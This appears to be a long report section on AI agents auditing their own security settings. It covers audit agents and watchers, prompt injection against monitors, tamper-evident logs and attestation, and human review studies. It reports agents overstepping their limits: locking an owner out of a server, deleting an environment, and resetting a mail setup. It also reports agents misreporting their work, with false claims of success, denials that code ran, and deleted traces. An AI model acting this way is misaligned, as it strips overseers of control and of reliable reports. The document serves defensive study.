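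Song repeated the comparison of pairs on published results from another benchmark, where models had looked for errors in answers. The mixed pair's advantage was 0.5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. In a small side test that did involve security, three models each audited two C libraries as an attacker, a defender and a software architect in turn. Findings overlapped less when the model changed than when the role changed. But nobody confirmed that the findings were real faults, so the lower overlap could come from different false alarms.

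The experiment gives moderate support for adding a strong model from another developer, but little for adding a weak one just because it is different. Even the best pair of reviewers missed 65 of the 150 errors.

### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem across a much larger set of models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. According to Song's summary, the study covered more than 350 models, and the rate on one leaderboard was about 60%. Random guessing among three wrong options would give about 33%.

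Models' errors matched more often when the models came from the same developer, had the same underlying architecture, or were individually more accurate. An operator who chooses the two strongest available models as reviewers is therefore likely to get a pair that shares more blind spots.

Two strong models can miss fewer faults together than two weaker ones, even when the strong models' misses are more correlated. Suppose two weaker models each miss 20% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for joint misses, 8.8% of faults get past both. If two stronger models each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.5, only 5.5% get past both. These numbers are invented, but they show why an operator shouldn't choose a poor reviewer just to reduce the correlation.

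Kim and colleagues' results suggest that separate models fail in similar ways, but choosing the same wrong option in a test is different from overlooking the same open port. The results don't show how strongly models' errors correlate in security audits, and nobody appears to have measured this for agents' configurations.

### An audit agent with access to nine machines

Some organisations already use separate agents as auditors. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare technology company that ran nine OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine, and used another OpenClaw agent, called Tony, to audit them. The case is especially relevant because it involves live agent configurations.

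Tony could log in to all nine machines. It searched configuration files, start-up scripts, command histories and working folders for exposed credentials, and checked who could read sensitive files. It also compared security settings across the machines and confirmed that each agent had the company's current rules against prompt injection. A self-auditing agent would struggle to make that comparison because it usually sees only its own machine, so it can't tell when the other eight have a protection it lacks.

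The initial audit, on 11 March 2026, produced four high-severity findings. One machine's start-up script contained 12 credentials, and another start-up script contained a key for Amazon's cloud service. Two machines had configuration files that every local account could read, much like fault B on the home server. Automated procedures repaired all four the same day by removing the credentials from the scripts and restricting the files to their owner, and a further check confirmed the changes. Four medium-severity findings, about credentials scattered through working folders, were still open when Maiti compiled the results.

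The repairs may have been incomplete. The procedures backed up the start-up scripts before changing them, and the backups presumably still contained the keys. Maiti's account of the repairs doesn't mention replacing any keys, although other programs could have read them while they were exposed.

Tony found nothing above low severity on six of the nine machines, which Maiti reports as clean. Nobody planted known faults or had a person repeat the audit, so we can't tell how many faults Tony missed. All four serious findings were of a kind a simple program can detect, so they are weak evidence of Tony's judgement. Tony was also built on the same software as the agents it audited and probably used the same family of models, so Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol would give it a low component grade.

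The design also concentrates access. Before the company introduced Tony, an attacker who took over one agent controlled one machine, but an attacker who takes over Tony can log in to all nine. Maiti calls this the audit agent paradox, because the auditor needs broad access to do its work and therefore becomes the most valuable target. The company limited what Tony's cloud account could do and kept logs of its actions that Tony couldn't alter, but these measures did not remove the problem.

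Maiti suggests separating scanning from repair and giving each job its own permissions. An attacker who took over the scanner could then no longer change settings everywhere. But the scanner could still read every file it inspects, including the credentials it is looking for, unless a simple program on each machine masks those credentials first.

### A watcher that can interrupt the agent

ClawKeeper, Liu and colleagues' set of protections for OpenClaw, includes a separate reviewer called the watcher. The watcher follows what an agent is doing and can interrupt it, whereas Tony inspects machines for faulty settings.

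The watcher is a second copy of OpenClaw that does no work for the user. Plugins it installs in the working agent send it the conversation and a record of each tool call. If an action looks dangerous, the watcher either makes the working agent pause and ask the user for permission or stops the task. In one demonstration, a user told the agent to decode a string of text and run the result as a command. The watcher detected that the decoded command would modify files and asked for confirmation. In another, the agent was told to keep retrying a privileged command that had failed, and the watcher ended the run.

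A watcher can help with a fault that a review of settings has missed. If nobody notices the hidden instructions in the home server's extension (fault F), the watcher might still catch the assistant when it tries to follow them. But the watcher reads the working agent's conversation, so it may read the hidden instructions too. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that an injection that deceives an agent also tends to deceive a monitor from the same model family. Liu and colleagues tested with only one model, GLM-5, so their results don't show whether a watcher with a different model would resist better.

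Liu and colleagues argue that the watcher is harder to disable than an ordinary plugin because it runs as a separate process, and this holds when the attack is an instruction to uninstall a plugin. But the working agent installs the watcher, and the watcher gets its information from plugins inside that agent. If an attacker controls the agent during installation, or can alter those plugins later, the watcher may receive a false or incomplete record.

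The operator can run the watcher on the same machine or in the cloud. A watcher on the same machine can also scan local files and skills, but it uses about as many resources as another agent. A watcher in the cloud can supervise many agents, but their conversations have to be sent to another server.

The published success rates of 85% to 90% are for ClawKeeper as a whole. The only separate figure for the watcher comes from a simulation in which its success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it processed 100 attacks. No test compared the watcher with the same model monitoring itself, so the benefit of using a separate watcher remains unmeasured.

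### Twenty audits and a program that barely worked

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used fresh-session reviews on a larger scale. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their documentation. The study covers code, but its division of work could also suit a configuration audit.

After one agent wrote a program, a second agent with a clean context compared it with the documentation, a list of required features and a set of tests. The second agent could accept the program, return it for repair or refer an ambiguity to a person. It had a written account of the program's purpose but not the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. Once the program passed, another agent with a clean context looked for security faults. Every repair went back through the earlier audit, and the security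 audits continued until they found no serious or moderate faults, for at most 20 rounds.

These agents found many real faults. In the file viewer *less*, they used the source code to identify inputs that might cause trouble, then ran the program with standard debugging tools. They found reads outside the permitted memory and more than 200 uses of uninitialised memory. In the command shell *dash*, an agent traced how an error could leave old information behind and cause an endless loop.

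But the reviews also missed faults that were easy to see in use. The new version of *less* accepted 11 command-line options and then ignored them. The fault survived four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. Repeated audits could miss Fault D, the sandbox that nobody switched on, in the same way.

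The most extreme case was *make*, a program that builds software from source code. It passed all the tests the agents wrote and went through more than 20 audits against the documentation, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and the repairs took about another week.

Later audits often found faults that earlier ones had missed, and they sometimes corrected the auditors' errors. In the search program *grep*, one auditor wrongly reported that a negative limit on the number of results should be rejected. An agent changed the program, and the next auditor reread the manual and reversed the change. On a live server, though, a similar mistake might have locked the family out before the next audit corrected it.

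At the end, Shafique and colleagues tested the programs by feeding them large amounts of random and mutated input. They found 5 distinct crashes or hangs in the AI-written versions and 19 in the standard human-written versions. The result is impressive for the whole process, but they had no version made without the separate audits, so nobody can say how much the audits contributed. The test also doesn't detect missing features unless they cause a crash.

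The failure of *make* shows why a second reviewer needs evidence that the first one didn't produce. The program and its tests came from the same documentation, and further audits against that documentation did not reveal how little the program could do, but using it to build real software did. On the home server, a family member can try to open the control port from a phone without a password, and then restore a file from last night's backup. If the restore fails, the repairs have broken the backups, even if several models approved the settings.

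## When the audited agent controls the settings and the records

To fix the faults as well as find them, the family's assistant needs permission to change its own settings. With that permission, it can loosen a protection as easily as tighten one, and if it also keeps the records, the family may never find out.

### One permission for tightening and loosening

The home server's control port (fault A) is open because of a few words in a configuration file. To close the port, the assistant needs write access to that file. Operating systems normally grant write access to a whole file, not to particular changes, so the same access lets the assistant remove a password or switch off the sandbox.

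An agent might loosen a security setting by mistake, for example by misreading the documentation, or to finish a task. Suppose backups fail because the list of permitted internet addresses leaves out the cloud provider. An agent told to fix them could open the list to every address and truthfully report that the backups work again.

The assistant may also read text containing instructions to loosen a setting. In 2025 a researcher found that attackers could make a coding assistant switch off its own approval prompts, a flaw that has since been fixed. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, notes that well-designed agents can no longer edit their own settings, but the problem returns when different agents share a machine and can edit each other's. If the family also runs a coding agent on the server, the family has to protect the assistant's settings from both agents.

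An agent's written instructions need the same protection. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to break live OpenClaw agents that had email, chat and a shell. Each agent could edit its own operating instructions, which the harness gives to the model on every turn. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) counts the system prompt as part of an agent's trusted computing base, the components whose compromise undermines the whole system's security. The instruction files serve much the same purpose as a system prompt, so these agents could rewrite part of what their own security depended on.

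### Extensions that give the auditor instructions

An auditor can find the hidden instructions in fault F only by reading the extension's text, and a model that reads those instructions may follow them. Microsoft describes the same risk in AI tools that review proposed code changes, which put outsiders' text into the model's prompt. Anthropic warns that its own security-review tool for code changes is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. That advice is reasonable for code review, but an auditor limited to trusted extensions would never examine the one that causes fault F.

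The auditing assistant's permissions determine how much harm the hidden text can do. If the assistant can only read files and write a report, the text may lead it to call the extension harmless. If it can also change settings, the text may include a "repair" that gives the extension more access. If it can suppress findings, the text may lead it to record the extension as trusted, which would also hide the problem from later audits.

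Maiti's suggestion to separate scanning from repair also helps here. The family could use a model with no tools to read each extension and return a short verdict in a fixed format. The hidden text might still cause a wrong verdict, but it couldn't change the server. The assistant that makes the repairs would receive the verdict without the text.

### Repairs that lock out the owner

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. Rentier Digital's *My AI Locked Me Out of My Own Server* is one user's account of an audit that went wrong. The user asked an AI assistant to review the remote-login settings and performance of a rented server. The assistant returned seven findings, and the user approved turning off one login feature and stopping a program that used too much memory.

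Within about thirty seconds, the assistant had also barred the administrator account from logging in, deleted that account's login keys and changed the rules on who could connect. It put one of the new lines in a part of the configuration file where the login program does not allow it. When the assistant restarted the program, it rejected the file and locked everyone out. The user needed two hours, the hosting provider's separate console and a lot of help from the same assistant to get back in.

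Nobody has verified this story, and its numbers are slightly inconsistent, because the published list of seven unapproved changes includes neither of the two approved ones. But the failure is an ordinary technical one. A syntax check before the restart would have caught the error, and a second open login session would probably have preserved access.

Rentier Digital blames the assistant for treating a request to audit as a request to fix. That is plausible, but the assistant also had full write access for a job that only required reading. The user later added a rule to the assistant's instruction file against directly changing remote-login settings. The assistant could still overlook that rule, but removing its write access would prevent the change.

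A larger incident shows the same problem outside security work. In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that displays customers' costs failed in one region of mainland China for about 13 hours, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon disputes this and blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Whichever account is right, this means that someone other than the agent or the engineer using it makes the decision.

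### The reference monitor

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, which James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. Some users might write hostile programs, so the computer could not rely on programs to follow access rules. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device against a list of what that program may do.

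He set three requirements for the mechanism. Programs must not be able to tamper with it, it must check every access, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. An agent that enforces its own restrictions fails all three. It can edit the rules, it may have a second tool that reaches the same file without a check, and nobody can completely test a language model.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommend least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires. They also recommend separation of privilege, which means requiring two keys held by different parties where feasible, so that no single accident or deception can defeat the protection. In a self-audit, the agent can propose a repair while a person decides whether to apply it.

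Ziv Karliner of Pillar Security applies the same reasoning to agents in SC Media. He argues that a model does not have permission to take an action just because it judges that the action would help with its task, so the tools and access controls around the model have to enforce limits on what it can do.

### Taking the settings out of the agent's hands

The family can start by transferring ownership of the configuration file to a user account other than the one that runs the assistant's commands, so that the assistant can read the file but not change it. Marking the file read-only is not enough if the assistant's account owns it, because a file's owner can make it writable again. The folder also needs protection, since a program that can write to a folder can usually replace the files in it. So does the start-up script that sets which configuration OpenClaw loads.

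The next safeguard is enforcement by the operating system. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks a command's text before running it, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. A command that does more than its name suggests is therefore still restricted by the sandbox. An organisation's administrators can also centrally require the sandbox and stop the model from retrying blocked commands outside it. Other settings make Claude Code ignore internet domains or readable folders that a developer adds locally, but they don't block local additions to the list of commands exempt from the sandbox.

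With these limits in place, the agent can't repair anything directly, but it can ask a small program running under the other account to apply a repair from a short list, such as "restrict this key file to its owner" or "switch the sandbox on". OpenClaw's narrow `--fix` option is a rough model for this. If every repair on the list tightens a setting and the program accepts no other instructions, the agent can tighten settings without being able to loosen them.

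Such a list can't deal with a fault that nobody anticipated, and even a repair that only tightens the settings can break the backups. The program should therefore save the old settings and check the new file for errors before using it. It could also restore the old settings unless a family member confirms within a few minutes that everything still works. Some network routers have long offered this option for remote changes, and it would probably have spared Rentier Digital's author the two hours.

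The agent should also need a person's approval to suppress findings, because otherwise it could turn a failed audit into a clean one without fixing anything. OpenClaw requires approval when an agent adds or removes a suppression with a shell command, unless the shell has full access and approval prompts are turned off. This exception is meant for trusted local automation, but OpenClaw's default for a single trusted operator also runs commands without approval, so the exception may well apply to the family's assistant. The documented rule covers only shell commands, so the family should check whether the assistant's file editor can change the same setting.

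If the family requests the audit's output in JSON, a structured data format, the suppressed findings appear in a separate list. Someone should read that list directly rather than rely on the assistant's summary of it.

Saltzer and Schroeder also considered relying on a dependable record of break-ins instead of stronger prevention. They thought this would rarely work for computers, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the records of it.

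### Reports of work that did not happen

An agent can give a false account of its work even when no attacker controls it. In one case from Shapira and colleagues, someone who was not the agent's owner emailed it a fictional password as a secret, then asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After the person pressed it further and approved a drastic solution, it reset its entire local mail setup and falsely said that the secret was gone.

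The owner then opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message containing the secret still there. The agent had destroyed its own access to email, which the owner had to set up again. The next day, the agent published a post about the incident in which it claimed that "Nuclear options work".

The agent had confused its local copy with the provider's, and a self-audit could easily make the same mistake. An assistant that deletes the cloud token from the home server has not revoked it, so anyone with another copy can still use it. The original mistake was made by a live agent, and Shapira and colleagues mention several other cases in which an agent reported success but the state of the system showed otherwise. They were looking for vulnerabilities and did not measure how often such failures occur.

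The available figures on unfaithful reports come from coding work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the session's record supported. They also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69.3% of these overstated the agent's success. One agent added code to create missing database tables and said this ensured the tables would exist, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user found out only when the same errors came back.

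Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built and improved other agents and then reported on the result. The records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. In four of the nine, the agent said that its code worked or had been verified, although the final version had never run. An auditing agent would make the same error if it tested the control port, edited the configuration again and then reported the earlier test result. The family therefore has more reason to believe "I could not check the cloud token" than "everything is now secure".

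A report can also mislead by leaving things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) used the same questions to test how much information about a task could be recovered from the full record of the work and from the agent's reports. Over 37 tasks, the share recovered was 40.7 percentage points lower with the reports. The gap was still 34.8 points for 30 repairs that had passed hidden tests, so reports can be incomplete even when the work is good.

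In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with records from a monitor outside the agents' environment. They gave 15 models an ordinary data-processing task in a folder that contained an untrusted file. The file's code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of those 62, the final report didn't mention the security problem. In three trials, the agent's report included a denial that the code had run, and in one of those the monitor had recorded 19 runs. In ten trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the trace the code had left.

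Many of these omissions probably reflect ignorance rather than concealment. In 52 of the 62 trials, the agent had not explicitly recognised how the file could run by the time the file first ran. But an operator who reads only the report can't tell ignorance from concealment, and in some trials even inspecting the folder would have revealed no trace.

Software can find many false claims if it has a good record of the session. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the preceding record. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. The same underlying model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. They tested the detector on reports they had labelled themselves, so it may do less well elsewhere. It is also only useful if the record is genuine.

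### Who could have altered the evidence

On many agents' machines, the record of the agent's actions is an ordinary file. *I Audited My Own Agent Environment. Here's What I Found* (Reed, 2026) is a blog post whose stated author is an OpenClaw agent. According to the post, the agent's session transcripts are in its own workspace, where it can edit or delete them. After the audit, the agent began keeping a separate log of its actions, which it can also edit. Nobody has verified the post, but this arrangement is possible for an agent that has a shell and runs under the account that owns its log.

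Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol grades evidence from 0 to 3, depending on who could alter it without detection. It also grades who controls an auditor and what the auditor shares with the agent.

| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that it reveals | Tampering that can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None | Any |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the agent | Later changes by the operator, host or provider |
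| 2 | Signed records in a log whose state an outside witness has recorded | The above, and later changes by the operator, host or provider | False records that the provider creates before they enter the log |
| 3 | Records produced inside attested software | The above, and false records from the provider | Compromise of the hardware or keys behind the attestation |

An audit's evidence gets the lowest grade among the records its conclusion depends on. If the assistant supplies a signed log of its repairs but only its own word that it tested the port, the evidence for any conclusion that relies on the test gets a grade of 0.

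Grade 1 may be enough for the family. They can have the harness send a copy of every tool call to another machine that the assistant can't log in to, and they have no reason to falsify their own logs. But when a customer's data passes through a company's agent, the company could rewrite its logs after an incident. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, an internal audit that uses provider logs can't detect such rewriting, however careful the auditors are.

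### A genuine record of part of the system

Evidence with the highest grade can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements by a verification provider, which examined its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. The provider excluded 82 because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of these, the provider's program had stopped reading at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The other eight exceeded the limit when the program decompressed data it had already cut off.

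A program can compute a correct digital fingerprint of such a partial reading, sign it and store it safely. Even if nobody tampers with that record, it doesn't cover the content beyond the limit. The provider also found 298 pages whose fingerprint had changed between readings. Of these, 294 still had the same length, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to state the scope of each important record separately from its grade. Auditors have to say whether they finished reading the record, what it was supposed to cover, and what was left out and why. Auditors who don't report this may draw conclusions only about the part they read.

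The same problem arises with agents' configurations. Even a perfectly protected record of an OpenClaw audit would contain nothing about files the audit skips, such as a backup script outside OpenClaw's folders.

### What logs and attestation prove

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. As long as the agent can't access the program that enforces this rule, the log shows that entries haven't changed since they were written. But an entry may have been false from the start, and some actions may be missing from the log. For example, if the agent starts a background program, the log may contain the command that started it but nothing the program did afterwards.

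Cryptography makes changes to a log easier to detect. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches the one that follows it. Someone who controls the whole log can hide a change by recalculating every later fingerprint. Digital signatures prevent this unless that person also has the signing key. An outside witness who regularly receives a fingerprint of the entire log can detect changes made even by someone with the key, because a rewritten log will no longer match the fingerprints the witness has.

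This is why two scales for rating logs can disagree. *Auditable Agents* gives signed records its top level, 3. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, signed records can reach only level 2, and only if an outside witness has recorded the log's state.

Protecting the records adds little delay. *Auditable Agents* reports on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed, hash-chained record of it. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

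The record must also contain the details needed to check each rule. Suppose the family requires a person to approve every suppression. If the log lists the suppressions but not the approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the assistant followed the rule. *Auditable Agents* calls such a rule undecidable from the record, however many events the log contains.

Public agent projects appear to be poorly prepared for this kind of audit, though the evidence is indirect. *Auditable Agents* reports that a scan of six well-known projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The paper argues that a system with such faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. But the scan measured security faults in code, not the quality of logs, and only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. Most of the same scanner's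 findings on OpenClaw were probably false alarms, so the number of real faults in the six projects is surely lower than 617.

Logs describe what an agent did, while signed start-up records describe which software it was running. On a computer with a suitable security chip, each program in the start-up sequence fingerprints the next one before running it and sends the fingerprint to the chip. The chip combines each fingerprint with the earlier ones into a single value, which software can't reset without restarting the machine. If the family asks for this value, the chip signs it. A mismatch with the expected value shows that the start-up sequence has changed.

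Such a record shows only what the machine loaded when it started, so it stays the same if the assistant opens the control port an hour later. It includes OpenClaw's configuration file only if someone has added that file to the sequence.

Remote attestation lets a remote auditor check this kind of evidence. In the version Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, the agent runs in a protected area of the processor, which produces a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the agent's code and configuration. The auditor compares that fingerprint with a published value and confirms that the key that signs the agent's records belongs to the same protected software. The auditor then checks each important record's signature and place in the log, and checks that later versions of the log are consistent with earlier ones. Finally, the auditor repeats the important checks with different tools.

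If all of this succeeds, the auditor knows that the expected software produced the records and that nobody has changed them since. The auditor still doesn't know whether the configuration is safe. If the family published a fingerprint of its server as it stands, with the port open and the sandbox off, the server would pass attestation. Attestation also wouldn't stop the expected software from following the hidden instructions in fault F. The procedure fails if someone compromises the hardware or the manufacturer's keys.

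### A checker that the agent built

All of these methods depend on software, and inspecting that software may not be enough. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, that had been altered to add a secret way in whenever it compiled the Unix login program. It also copied the alteration into any new version of itself that it compiled, so Thompson could delete the alteration from the source code, and anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong.

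A milder version of this problem arises when an agent writes or installs its own scanner. The agent may be able to use its shell to replace the scanner or change which copy runs, so a clean source file is weak evidence about which program produced the result. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to record which rules a tool loaded, because a package can keep its name and version number while loading fewer rules without warning.

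This can go wrong without anyone intending harm. If the assistant believes that a sandbox is active once its options are filled in, it will probably write a script that checks only the options and misses fault D. Running the script every night won't help, because it repeats the assistant's mistake.

The family can avoid much of this by downloading the scanner on a laptop that the assistant has never used and checking a copy of the server's settings there. The laptop can't show which settings the running server enforces, but it can test from outside whether the control port requires a password. Thompson's argument still applies, since the family has to trust the people who built the laptop's compiler and operating system, but it doesn't have to trust anything the assistant could have changed.

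## How human security review compares

An agent's self-audit should be compared with the review people would otherwise do, and people miss faults too. The evidence about people comes from a survey of administrators who run real servers and networks, and from experiments in which programmers reviewed code. None of it covers AI agent configurations.

### Why people misconfigure systems

In *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (2018), Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues studied the people who set up and maintain computer systems. They interviewed six administrators online and used the answers to design a questionnaire. In the summer of 2017 they received 221 usable replies, nearly half from people working in Germany.

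Most respondents had made mistakes that mattered for security. When asked in general terms, 170 (77%) said they had misconfigured something. The questionnaire then listed 12 specific mistakes, such as weak passwords and missing authentication. With those answers counted, the number rose to 196 (89%). Respondents had made an average of 4.3 of the 12 mistakes. The most common were late or missing updates, faulty scripts and faulty firewall rules.

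Respondents also reported what had contributed to the misconfigurations they came across at work. The most common factors were a lack of knowledge (79%), one person having sole responsibility (77%), a lack of experience (76%) and too little quality assurance (73%). Fewer blamed unqualified leadership (39%) or financial decisions (31%). The system-related cause they named most often was the use of default settings.

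The interviews suggest how these factors work together. One administrator said that getting a new system to work usually matters more than finding out which settings make it secure. Another had misconfigured a firewall and exposed many of a hospital's internal systems. He was just out of school, had little training, and had a manager who expected him to work things out himself.

Lack of knowledge is probably less of a problem for an agent, since it can recall or look up the documentation for most products. The other causes also apply to agents. A self-audit gives an agent sole responsibility without quality assurance, because the same agent may choose a setting, check it and report on it. An agent told to get the backups working also has the same reason as a busy administrator to stop once they work.

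The respondents volunteered, mostly through professional communities, so they may care more about their work than the average administrator. All the figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The survey is nine years old, but May, Biermann and colleagues (2025) still cite it for the human side of the problem in their work on vulnerable configurations.

### How the faults come to light

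The administrators Dietrich and colleagues interviewed described discovering misconfigurations through incidents, by accident and in audits. One said administrators may look for the source of a worm on their network and only then realise that a print server runs Windows and hasn't been updated for years. Another had been searching a shared folder for something else when he found files he should not have been able to open. Six interviews are too few to show how common each route is.

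Security incidents don't reliably reveal misconfigurations. In the survey, nearly all of the 221 respondents had misconfigured something, but only 68 (31%) said that a misconfiguration had led to a security incident. Some may not have noticed an attack. Even so, most of these faults apparently stay harmless until someone exploits them, so nobody has a reason to look for them. Fault D on the home server, the sandbox that nobody switched on, could go unnoticed for years.

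Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee a lasting repair. About 71% of respondents thought their organisation's security had improved after someone discovered a misconfiguration, but several wrote that their employers never made the planned changes or later reversed them. In the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, attackers exploited a flaw that had had a patch available for months. Frequent rechecks would help with such lapses, and an agent or a scanner can run them using very few resources, while a person soon finds them tedious.

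### What reviewers find in code

Surveys can't show how many faults people overlook, because nobody reports a fault they never noticed. Experiments with planted faults can.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them experienced programmers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about security. Of the 80 people whose version allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field, 52 (65%) found the fault. The other 66 received a version that accepted a negative number of holidays, so an employee who "bought" minus five days would be paid for them. Only 14 of these reviewers (21%) found the fault.

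Both faults occur because the program fails to check its input, but textbooks describe only SQL injection, so a reviewer has to work out the holiday trick alone. The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and let them look again. Of the 146 participants, 60 still did not find it.

A similar difference seems likely for settings. The open control port (fault A) is a textbook problem, but a reviewer who has never read about an attack combining an open group chat with a cloud token has to think of it independently.

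A second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether instructions help reviewers. The researchers gave 150 people a 160-line code change with two faults. The change wrote users' personal data to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. Each reviewer received one of four sets of instructions, chosen at random.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the data in the log | Found MD5 |
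|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its own count of 28 out of 41 gives 68%.)

The paper reports that a single instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but the eightfold increase is in the odds, not the probability. The share of reviewers who found the MD5 fault was roughly three times as high with the instruction as without it.

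The checklists added no significant improvement. Even with a seven-item list written for this code and its faults, 22 of 41 reviewers missed the data in the log. In Firouzi and colleagues' tests on infrastructure files, by contrast, a more detailed prompt clearly helped the models. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but long checklists may help models more than people.

Reviewers without security instructions most often said they missed the log because they were focusing on something else, such as the structure of the code. Some who missed MD5 did not know it was unsafe, and one assumed that someone else would assess security separately. Another, who had been told to look for security problems, expected another part of the software to set the method. Sonnet 4.6 made similar assumptions when it reviewed Airbnb's code.

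Braz and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more real ones only because they reported more issues overall.

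Everyday code reviews rarely mention security. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, concerned possible security flaws. Most changes may have had no such flaw, so this figure doesn't measure how many flaws reviewers missed.

### Why the scores of people and models are hard to compare

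Sonnet 4.6 found 71% of the known faults in existing code at Airbnb, while prompted human reviewers found 46% to 68% of the two faults in the Java change. These figures don't show that the model is better, because the volunteers read 160 unfamiliar lines for a five-dollar donation to charity, while the model searched a company's codebase for different faults. A fair test would give both the same material and the same information about its purpose, and count false alarms as well as misses. No such test appears to exist for agents' configurations.

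The existing tests of models also do not measure what people miss. In the infrastructure study, human reviewers decided which files contained faults. At Airbnb, people had found all the vulnerabilities used as correct answers. A fault that everyone had overlooked was not in the test, so a model got no credit for finding it. *Broken by Default* avoids this problem by using a solver, but no people took that test.

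Often, though, the choice is between a model's review and no review. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had three chatbots write scripts an office worker might want, such as one that sends a batch of emails. They note that companies often use such scripts without meaningful review. They then asked Claude Code to check the scripts, since a user without expertise would probably do the same.

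Claude Code reported 45 problems in nine scripts, five for each, which was the most the prompt allowed. Some of the problems were serious, but once duplicates were merged, the list also included unused code. A reviewer that always reports the maximum does little to help distinguish a dangerous script from a fairly safe one. Kahn and Hastings recorded the findings unchanged and acknowledge that this kind of review is not equivalent to an expert's.

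The family with the home server is in much the same position as the office worker. If the assistant didn't audit the server, probably no one would, and even a mediocre audit would likely find the open port.

### People are generous to themselves too

People have a weakness similar to models' self-attribution bias, though the evidence for it comes from surveys rather than controlled comparisons.

Dietrich and colleagues expected administrators to be reluctant to admit mistakes, so they asked separately about respondents' own misconfigurations and other people's. The average respondent had made 4.3 of the 12 kinds of mistake but had seen 8.4 of them. Ten colleagues may all see one person's default password, which explains part of the gap. But the gap was widest for plain breaches of good practice, including weak or default passwords, and the researchers suspect that respondents avoided thinking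 badly of themselves.

Programmers also seem to overstate how carefully they review. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers what they focus on in code review, and only nine mentioned security. After the researchers brought up security, 111 said they always consider it. Some may consider it without thinking of it as a focus, but "always" is hard to believe when so few mentioned it unprompted.

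In both surveys, the answers changed when the question became more specific. An operator can therefore ask colleagues or an agent "Does any account still have its original password?" rather than "Is the server secure?", because the specific question is harder to answer flatteringly.

Outside auditors don't solve the problem if they have a reason to please the company they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year field experiment there and found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and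 the factories reduced their pollution.

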